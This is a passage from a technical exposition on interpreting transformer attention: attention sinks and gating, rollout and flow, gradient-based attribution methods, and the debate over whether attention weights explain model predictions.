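If sinks exist because the attention weights must sum to 1, removing that requirement should eliminate them. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) by training small Llama-style models from scratch. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Attention in the small models | Heads with a sink on the first token |
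|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% |

The sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues used the sigmoid and came back when they rescaled the weights. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the sigmoid lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the prediction error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

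In another experiment, they gave every head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector fixed at zero, so attending to it was a no-op. About 73% of heads then had their sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. When the researchers replaced the zero vector with a long one, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key, and the first token became a sink again in 25.9%. This is the best evidence for the no-op explanation in GPT-style models, because changing the effect of attending to the sink changed where the heads attended.

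*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models make the first token stand out. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text. An early feed-forward network then makes a few entries of the token's vector enormous. Normalisation scales the vector down, which leaves the other entries close to zero, so the first token's key is nearly the same whatever the word is. In some heads, most queries match this key better than any other.

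Attention sinks do not require such enormous entries. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step, its largest entry was 520 instead of 3,818, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed (44.7% instead of 46.0%). *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different models produce sinks in different ways, because each component it identifies in GPT-2 is missing from at least one other model that has sinks.

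Researchers disagree more about why sinks are useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep tokens from mixing so much information that their vectors become too similar. When they changed one word in a text for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the start token than with it. But removing that token also gives a model input unlike its training data. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

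Their account predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, and they found this in models with about 120 million parameters. Sun and colleagues, using models with 7 billion, found little change when they raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The share of heads with a sink fell to 13% when they stopped training on predictions in the first 1,024 positions. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful. Both groups think sinks limit how much a head takes in, but they disagree about whether long texts create the need for them.

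### Models without sinks

A simple way to let a head do nothing is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax, as Miller proposed in 2023:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

If a head gives three tokens a score of -3 each, ordinary softmax still assigns each a weight of 0.333. With the extra 1 in softmax's denominator, each gets 0.043, and the head adds very little. Xiao and colleagues found that adding the 1 helped only partly in a small model, which still needed a few of the first tokens to reach its best perplexity. Training with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text worked better.

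A more thorough solution is a gate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

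The gate has to depend on the input. When the gates were the same for every token, the first token still got 36.4% of the attention. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own models, where gates that depended on the current vector cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, but fixed gates cut it only to 42.2%. Sinks therefore seem to act as a makeshift gate, which a model no longer needs when it has a built-in one.

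A gated model's attention maps are easier to look at but not necessarily to interpret. The gate acts after the attention weights, so the map doesn't show it. A head whose gate is nearly closed can show strong attention from "rusted" to "key" and still add almost nothing to the model's output. In an ungated model, the dark column at the sink would have suggested that the head was idle.

### When a sink carries information

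The summary explanation was probably wrong for [SEP], but Fesser and colleagues found something like it in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Fesser and colleagues call this second use "broadcast".

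In experiments, setting the value vector of a no-op sink to zero made little difference to the final patch vectors, while giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Removing the contribution of broadcast sinks did have an effect. Both kinds of sink appear as the same vertical stripe on an attention map, so readers can't tell them apart from the map alone.

### Reading a heatmap with a sink

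On a heatmap, a sink is one dark column that leaves little weight for the rest. In a model that answers questions about images, a sink can also highlight the wrong place. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used questions about small objects whose positions were known. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four image tokens outside the object received 66% of the attention within the image, and the most-attended token was never on the object.

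Zhang and colleagues then altered the keys of these sink tokens so that they no longer attracted attention. The most-attended token now lay on the object in 47% of cases, and in 72% for another model, InternVL3.5-8B. Yet accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in the four models of this kind, and most of the freed attention went to a sink in the text. Gemma 4 was an exception because its image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, so the model did use them.

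*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends filtering out sink tokens before drawing a map. This makes the other weights visible, but rescaling them to sum to 1 can mislead. If an idle head gives 0.97 to the sink, 0.02 to "key" and 0.01 to "the", filtering and rescaling raises the weight of "key" to 0.67, which looks like a strong link. Deleting the sink from the text and rerunning the model doesn't help either, because the model then computes different weights. In Gemma 7B, for example, the maps became much smoother without the start token. It is safer to hide the sink's column and leave the other weights unchanged, or to draw the lengths of the weighted vectors.

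## Tracing attention back to the input words: rollout and flow

Measuring vector lengths improves the map of a single layer, but a model's decision depends on all its layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention from a later layer back to the input words using only the attention weights.

Their main example was a small transformer that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. People know that "key" makes the verb singular and that the plural "cabinets" is a distraction. The model had six layers with eight attention heads each, and its classifier read the final vector of a [CLS] token, as in BERT. It predicted correctly 96% of the time.

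In the examples that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, attention from [CLS] was almost uniform in every layer above the third, even when the model was right. This includes the last layer, which seems the natural place to look because [CLS] collects information there for the last time. The attention was probably so uniform because earlier layers had already spread information about the subject over many positions, so [CLS] could learn that the subject was singular from the position of "cabinets" as easily as from that of "key".

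### What each position contains

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position reacts to a small change in each input token, and converted the results into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

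Here $x_i$ is the vector with which token *i* enters the model, and $e_j$ is the vector at position *j* after a given layer. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. But at 30% of the positions in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the token in the column label.

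The original token is still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, then picked the most similar input vector from the same text. This found the right token 93% of the time. So a column labelled "key" in a last-layer map does correspond to "key", but most of the information [CLS] collects from that position may come from other words.

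Their paper also introduced effective attention. They proved that in BERT-base, for texts of 66 tokens or more, other weights would generally give the same head output, even if the weights have to be positive and sum to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. Query and key vectors of limited length can't produce every possible table of weights, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives.

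Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, avoided this problem by using only texts of up to 64 tokens. They compared each head's attention weights with two sets of gradient-based shares. With shares for the vectors that enter the head, the correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. With shares for the original input tokens, it was below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median in the last four layers was below 0.25. A map from a deep layer therefore shows well which positions a head draws on, but is a poor guide to which words the information came from.

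Pascual and colleagues also concluded that [SEP] stores general context, because heads that attend mostly to [SEP] drew on the whole text when traced back to the input. This seems to contradict the no-op explanation. But their shares sum to 1 even for a head that adds almost nothing, so they don't measure how much of this context the head passes on. Vector lengths do, and they support the no-op explanation.

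### Rollout: multiplying the maps

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each route from a position in a later layer back to an input word, then adds up the products. For example, suppose a position gives a weight of 0.9 to position 1 in layer 2, and position 1 gave a weight of 0.8 to word 2 in layer 1. By this route, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the information comes from word 2.

Abnar and Zuidema first average the maps of all heads in a layer, which gives one table *W* per layer. They then account for the residual connection. If *V* holds the vectors of all tokens, the layer computes roughly *V* + *WV*, or (*W* + *I*)*V*, where *I* is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The rows of *W* + *I* sum to 2, so they halve it and multiply the results from the last layer *L* down to the first:

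$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L\, A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

A model with two tokens and two layers is enough to show the effect:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

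$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.585 & 0.415 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.585. The raw last-layer map gives the first position weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which suggests that the second word hardly matters there. Rollout gives 0.585 and 0.415, because layer 1 had already mixed much of the second word into the first position.

The same method works for a single head. The analyst multiplies that head's own map by the rollout of all the layers below it.

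### Flow: the narrowest pipe

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the entries of *A* as the capacities of pipes. It computes how much could pass between a later position and an input word without exceeding any pipe's capacity, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

In the example, the first position reaches the first word by two routes. One has pipes of 0.95 and 0.6 and can carry 0.6. The other has pipes of 0.05 and 0.3 and can carry 0.05, for a total of 0.65. The two routes to the second word can carry 0.4 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The two totals sum to 1.10 because flow is calculated separately for each word, so they are not shares.

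With more layers, routes share pipes, and adding up the flow along every route would exceed the capacity of some pipes. Flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which is slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where *d* is the number of layers and *n* the number of tokens. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, the formula for flow gives a value about 3 million times larger.

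### How well they matched other measures

To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then checked whether the attention scores for [CLS] ranked the tokens in the same order. They repeated the comparison with gradients, and also tried a smaller version of BERT, DistilBERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

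| Correlation with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal, verb model, first layer | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Token removal, verb model, last layer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model, last layer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, sentiment model, last layer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the verb model, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout through all six layers (0.69 against 0.71). In the first layer each column still stands for one word, so its maps don't need tracing.

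The results are much worse for sentiment, where all three methods' scores barely correlate with the gradients. The improvement over raw attention could be chance, since the test used only 100 sentences and the correlations varied widely between them. Gradients are not a definitive standard, but rollout's success on the verb task doesn't carry over to every classifier.

Individual examples also gave mixed results. In one sentence, the subject was "article" and the distracting noun was "systems". The model correctly chose the singular, and changing "article" to "articles" reversed its choice. Rollout and flow gave high scores to both nouns. In a sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject, and making that noun singular reversed the model's choice. So a high score can go to a word the model relied on, but also to a word that may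 have favored the opposite choice.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout gives every head in a layer the same importance. Suppose eleven heads are idle and put all their attention on [SEP], while the twelfth gives "key" a weight of 0.96. The average weight on "key" is then 0.08, even if the twelfth head is the only one that adds anything. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it counts the idle heads' attention to [SEP] as a transfer of information.

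The fixed half share for the residual connection is another rough guess. In BERT-base, rollout would credit other tokens with about 49% of each layer's output, far more than the 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. The choice of share can change the ranking, as it does for the first position in the two-token example:

| Share credited to attention | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
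| 20% | 0.826 | 0.174 |
| 50%, as in rollout | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| 100%, no residual connection | 0.240 | 0.760 |

The error also builds up over the layers. According to rollout, only $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, of a word stays in place through the residual connections of a 12-layer model. Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure attributes 10.7% of the vector at a word's position after 12 layers to that word. A little of the word can return to its position through attention, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

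For the same reason, rollout loses track of which position the analyst asked about. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, describe this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a table *P*:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert P_{ij} - P_{kj} \rvert$$

A coefficient of 0 means all rows are identical. In the two-token example, the coefficient is 0.3 for $A_1$, 0.7 for $A_2$ and 0.21 for their product. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements, with one token per measurement, and averaged the rollout over the test data. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, so every position in the deepest model had practically the same rollout. How fast the coefficient falls depends on the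 attention maps, so the rate may differ in a language model, but rollout multiplies the maps in the same way.

Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the model's output. For a review that reads "great cast, awful script", it therefore produces the same map whether the analyst asks why the classifier favoured "negative" or why it still gave "positive" some probability.

### Asking about a particular output

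Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication through the layers but changed what goes into it. They replaced each attention weight with a number that depends on the output in question:

$$\bar{A} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \nabla A_h \odot R_h \right)^{+}$$

For each of the *H* heads in a layer, $\nabla A_h$ contains the gradients of the chosen output with respect to the attention weights, and $R_h$ contains the relevance of those weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative results with 0. In the review, more attention to "awful" should raise the score for "negative", while more attention to "great" should lower it. The aim is for "awful" to stand out in the map for "negative" and "great" in the map for "positive".

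Relevance comes from an older technique that works backwards from the output. It gives the chosen output a relevance of 1 and divides this among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a number with relevance 0.9 was the sum of 4 and 2, the 4 receives 0.6 and the 2 receives 0.3. The technique repeats this division layer by layer, and the total relevance stays the same.

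Residual connections make relevance hard to divide because they add vectors whose entries can have opposite signs. If 101 and -100 add up to 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and -100. The total is still right, but the values soon grow too large. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two parts according to their absolute size, which here gives each about 0.5.

They tested the method mainly on a vision transformer that classifies photographs. They masked pixels in order of score and measured the model's average accuracy as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. If a method scores pixels well, masking the highest-scoring ones first should make accuracy fall quickly, and masking the lowest-scoring ones first should leave it high.

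| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Gradients and relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Gradients and relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

The full method scores best on both tests, though its lead over rollout is moderate. Most of its improvement over raw attention comes from gradients and relevance in the last layer alone, and tracing them through the other layers adds only a little.

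There is less evidence for text. Chefer and colleagues used a BERT model that classifies film reviews and compared the highest-scoring tokens with passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. The tokens their method selected matched these passages better than those selected by rollout or raw attention, which shows that its explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the same researchers later extended the approach to models that combine text with images and to encoder-decoder models.

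### Rollout in GPT-style models

In Abnar and Zuidema's verb model, every token can attend to every other. They warn that rollout and flow will favour early tokens in GPT-style models, where tokens can't attend to later ones. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Although no token gives the first one extra attention, the first token gets 73% of the last token's rollout after 6 layers and 94% after 12. The first token can pass information to later tokens but can't receive any from them, so its share grows with every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

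*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-style model. The paper's own method, AtMan, changes the attention instead of reading it. It takes one input token at a time, multiplies the attention scores that token receives by 0.1 before the softmax, in every head and layer, and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the continuation "fries", the token "burgers" had the largest effect.

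Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards 0, so a token with a negative score gets more attention instead of less. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a negative constant to the scores, which always reduces the attention, but this worked slightly worse with their image version of AtMan.

For the comparison, GPT-J answered questions about short paragraphs in which people had marked the answer. The researchers measured what share of each method's total score fell on the marked words. The answers averaged 3.4 tokens and the paragraphs 152.7, so a method that spread its score evenly would put about 2% of it there.

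| Method | Share of the score on the marked answer |
|---|---|
| Rollout, adapted to GPT-J | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 72.7% |
| AtMan | 73.7% |

These marks are a more reasonable standard here than in sentiment classification, because a model that copies its answer from a paragraph has to find it there, though GPT-J might still know some of the answers from its training. Rollout does far worse than the methods that take the output into account, but Deiseroth and colleagues don't mention correcting it for the limit on which tokens each position can attend to, so a corrected version might do better. In a similar test with images, rollout concentrated on the last two image patches. They suspect that this limit is the cause, although by itself it should favour the first tokens.

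AtMan scores only one point higher than Chefer and colleagues' gradient method, and the two differ more in compute and memory. AtMan runs the model once for every token it tests, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 runs. The gradient method needs far fewer runs but roughly twice the memory.

### Attention in newer token scores

More recent methods often use attention as one part of a token score. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies BERT's attention weights by their gradients, with negative gradients set to 0, and averages the results over all heads and layers. It then turns these averages into token scores using Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors according to what each adds to every possible group of the others.

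To test the scores, they masked growing shares of the highest-ranked tokens, up to half the text, and measured how far the model's output for a class fell. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more. They compared their scores with SHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values by running the model many times with different words masked.

| Ranking | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDb (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
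|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from [CLS], weighted by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone was clearly better than chance, and adding the gradients brought it close to SHAP or above it, using one forward and one backward pass. When Eggen and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens and masked the rest, SHAP was ahead on IMDb and AG News and about level on SST-2. Computing Shapley values contributed nothing to the [CLS] scores because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, each token adds the same amount to every group in this version, so its Shapley value is just its original score rescaled.

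Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network, ExpNet, to do the conversion. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer: in each of the 12 heads, the weight from [CLS] to the token and the weight from the token to [CLS]. It has only 417 parameters and outputs a probability that the token is important. Mihaila trained it on words that people, or in some cases the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had marked as reasons for a label. Each test used a task that was not in the training data. The scores are F1 values for agreement with the marked words:

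| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | CoLA (grammar) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Chefer and colleagues' later method | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Rollout does worse than random guessing on SST-2, so it must often favour words that people don't consider important. The CoLA results are little help in judging the older methods, because Mihaila had each of them mark 15 tokens per sentence, which probably covers the whole of many CoLA sentences. All twelve scored between 0.32 and 0.36. ExpNet could choose how many tokens to mark, which may account for part of its lead. On a measure based only on the ranking of tokens, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

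ExpNet learned to predict which words people would mark, so its scores measure plausibility. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that removing words produces unnatural text and that a model can compensate for missing words. But one of Mihaila's results shows how unfaithful a plausible explanation can be. On HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only the weights from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full version. In the last layer, those weights affect only the tokens' own final vectors, and BERT's classifier reads only the final vector of [CLS]. The explanations that agreed best with people on this task therefore came entirely from weights that could not have influenced the prediction.

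## A film review and the dispute over whether attention explains predictions

Jain and Wallace open their case against attention as an explanation with a negative film review. The reviewer thought about leaving the theatre or going to sleep after 15 minutes, but watched to the end and concluded "what a waste of time". A classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. Jain and Wallace then put very different weights, centred on "was", into the same classifier, and the output was still 0.01.

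The classifier was not a transformer. It was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of the vectors:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The right-hand side shows how two sets of weights can give the same output. Each position has its own score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and attention only averages these scores. If "waste" and "was" both score -4.6, the output is 0.01 however attention is split between them. "Was" can score this low because its vector may contain information from the whole review.

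### What faithful weights should do

Jain and Wallace reason that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. A different set of weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise both sets would explain the same output equally well. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects, hospital notes, question answering, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

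To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of leaving the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, and 0.65 means they agree on 82.5%. For comparison, they also trained a simpler "averaging" network that processes each word separately, so no information moves between words before the attention layer.

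| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, averaging network | Leaving a word out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For the two-class tasks, these figures are for one class, and the other class gave similar results. Attention agrees only weakly with either measure in the recurrent network. It agrees much better in the averaging network, where the vector at "waste" represents only that word. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent layers weaken the agreement by mixing information between positions, as a transformer's layers also do.

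An average IMDb review has 179 words, most of them irrelevant, and the arbitrary ranking of those words could lower Kendall's tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that it should also lower the correlation between gradients and the effect of leaving a word out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the one exception for leaving a word out. Jain and Wallace admit that nobody can say exactly how strong the correlation should be.

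### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Testing the other premise takes a measure of how much a prediction changed and a measure of how different two sets of weights are. Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD) for predictions and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for weights:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert \hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i} \rvert, \qquad \text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, m] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, m]$$

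In the second formula, *m* is the average of the two sets of weights, and $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$. With two classes, TVD is the difference in probability, so a change from 0.01 to 0.03 gives a TVD of 0.02. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For two words, the JSD between weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 0.37.

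Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the model's output. For the "waste" review, it was 0.006. The output also barely changed for many other texts, even when one word had originally held most of the attention. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. These notes probably contain a few words that are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

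For each text, they then searched for "adversarial" weights that were as far as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum JSD of 0.69. The weights centred on "was" came from this search.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from adversarial weights, for two reasons.

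Their first objection is that attention weights can't be set freely, because the network computes them from the word vectors using parameters learned with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace ignored those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each review. They showed that the output layer would barely change its prediction if attention moved to "was", but not that any trained model would attend to "was" and still classify reviews well. Jain and Wallace concede that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

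Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They are not surprised that alternatives exist, since the classifier reduces the 179 attention weights of a typical IMDb review to a single number.

These objections are stronger against the adversarial search than against the shuffling. A search can exploit rare combinations of weights that random shuffles are unlikely to produce. If most shuffles leave the output unchanged, the particular weights made little difference to that prediction, whatever weights the attention layer would normally produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter respond by checking whether a task needs attention at all.

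### Four tests

For this check, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same recurrent network with uniform attention, so that every word had the same weight. F1 scores on the two news tasks hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks from the dispute because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first two rows of the table show the tasks they kept. The F1 gap on IMDb is only 0.023, so the "waste" review comes from a task where attention contributes rather little.

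| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
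| Word-by-word network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. On SST, the networks attended to much the same words. In notes on patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal, so the very different adversarial weights for those notes are less impressive.

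They also trained whole networks as adversaries, which meets their own objection about detached weights. Each adversary *a* learned to imitate the predictions of an ordinary network *b* while attending differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b]$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change. In a positive review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's search could move all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept the attention on several words above 0.1.

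But on IMDb, the numbers support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. One adversary had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights, not far from the maximum, yet its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905. Attention was harder to move on the diabetes notes, where an adversary with a JSD of 0.646 scored 0.690 instead of 0.775. (Other researchers later trained models specifically to hide which words they use.)

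The last test produced the bottom four rows of the table. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a network that processes each word separately and gave it ready-made attention weights. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the weights the recurrent network had learned, which was better than with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with adversarial weights. So the learned weights pick out useful words. Anaemia was an exception. They attribute this to its many positive examples and a handful of telling words, which kept the adversary's attention closer to the original.

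This is good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights capture a kind of word importance "which is not model-dependent", whereas a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model. The IMDb adversary that misled the word-by-word network still scored 0.905, so a recurrent network can classify reviews well while its attention weights are a poor guide to the useful words.

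Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial attention weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. But they argue that alternative weights are not a problem for users who only want a plausible explanation, and that researchers should test plausibility by asking people to judge the explanations. Jain and Wallace did not do this, but they were studying faithfulness.

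### Erasing the words with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by removing weights instead of inventing new ones. They set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. This test is easier for attention to pass because it concerns only the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words their information came from. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. In the last step, some networks attended to sentences and others to single words.

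Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item did. But in the recurrent networks that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84.2 to 89.6% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these networks typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason may be that several sentences each contain enough evidence for the decision, as the words "awful" and "dreadful" each do in the toy classifier.

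The researchers removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a gradient ranking, based on how strongly the probability of the chosen class responds to each attention weight. Attention generally needed fewer removals than the random ranking, but gradients needed fewer still. Of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences before applying attention, ten needed fewer removals with gradients than with attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, gradients needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse.

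Even with the better rankings, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large part of the text before the decision changed. In word-level networks, that could mean hundreds of words, which is too many for a useful explanation. Decisions changed much sooner in networks whose word vectors contained information only from close neighbours, and sooner still when the vectors contained no information from other words. In that last case, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging network. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

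### Does the model need attention?

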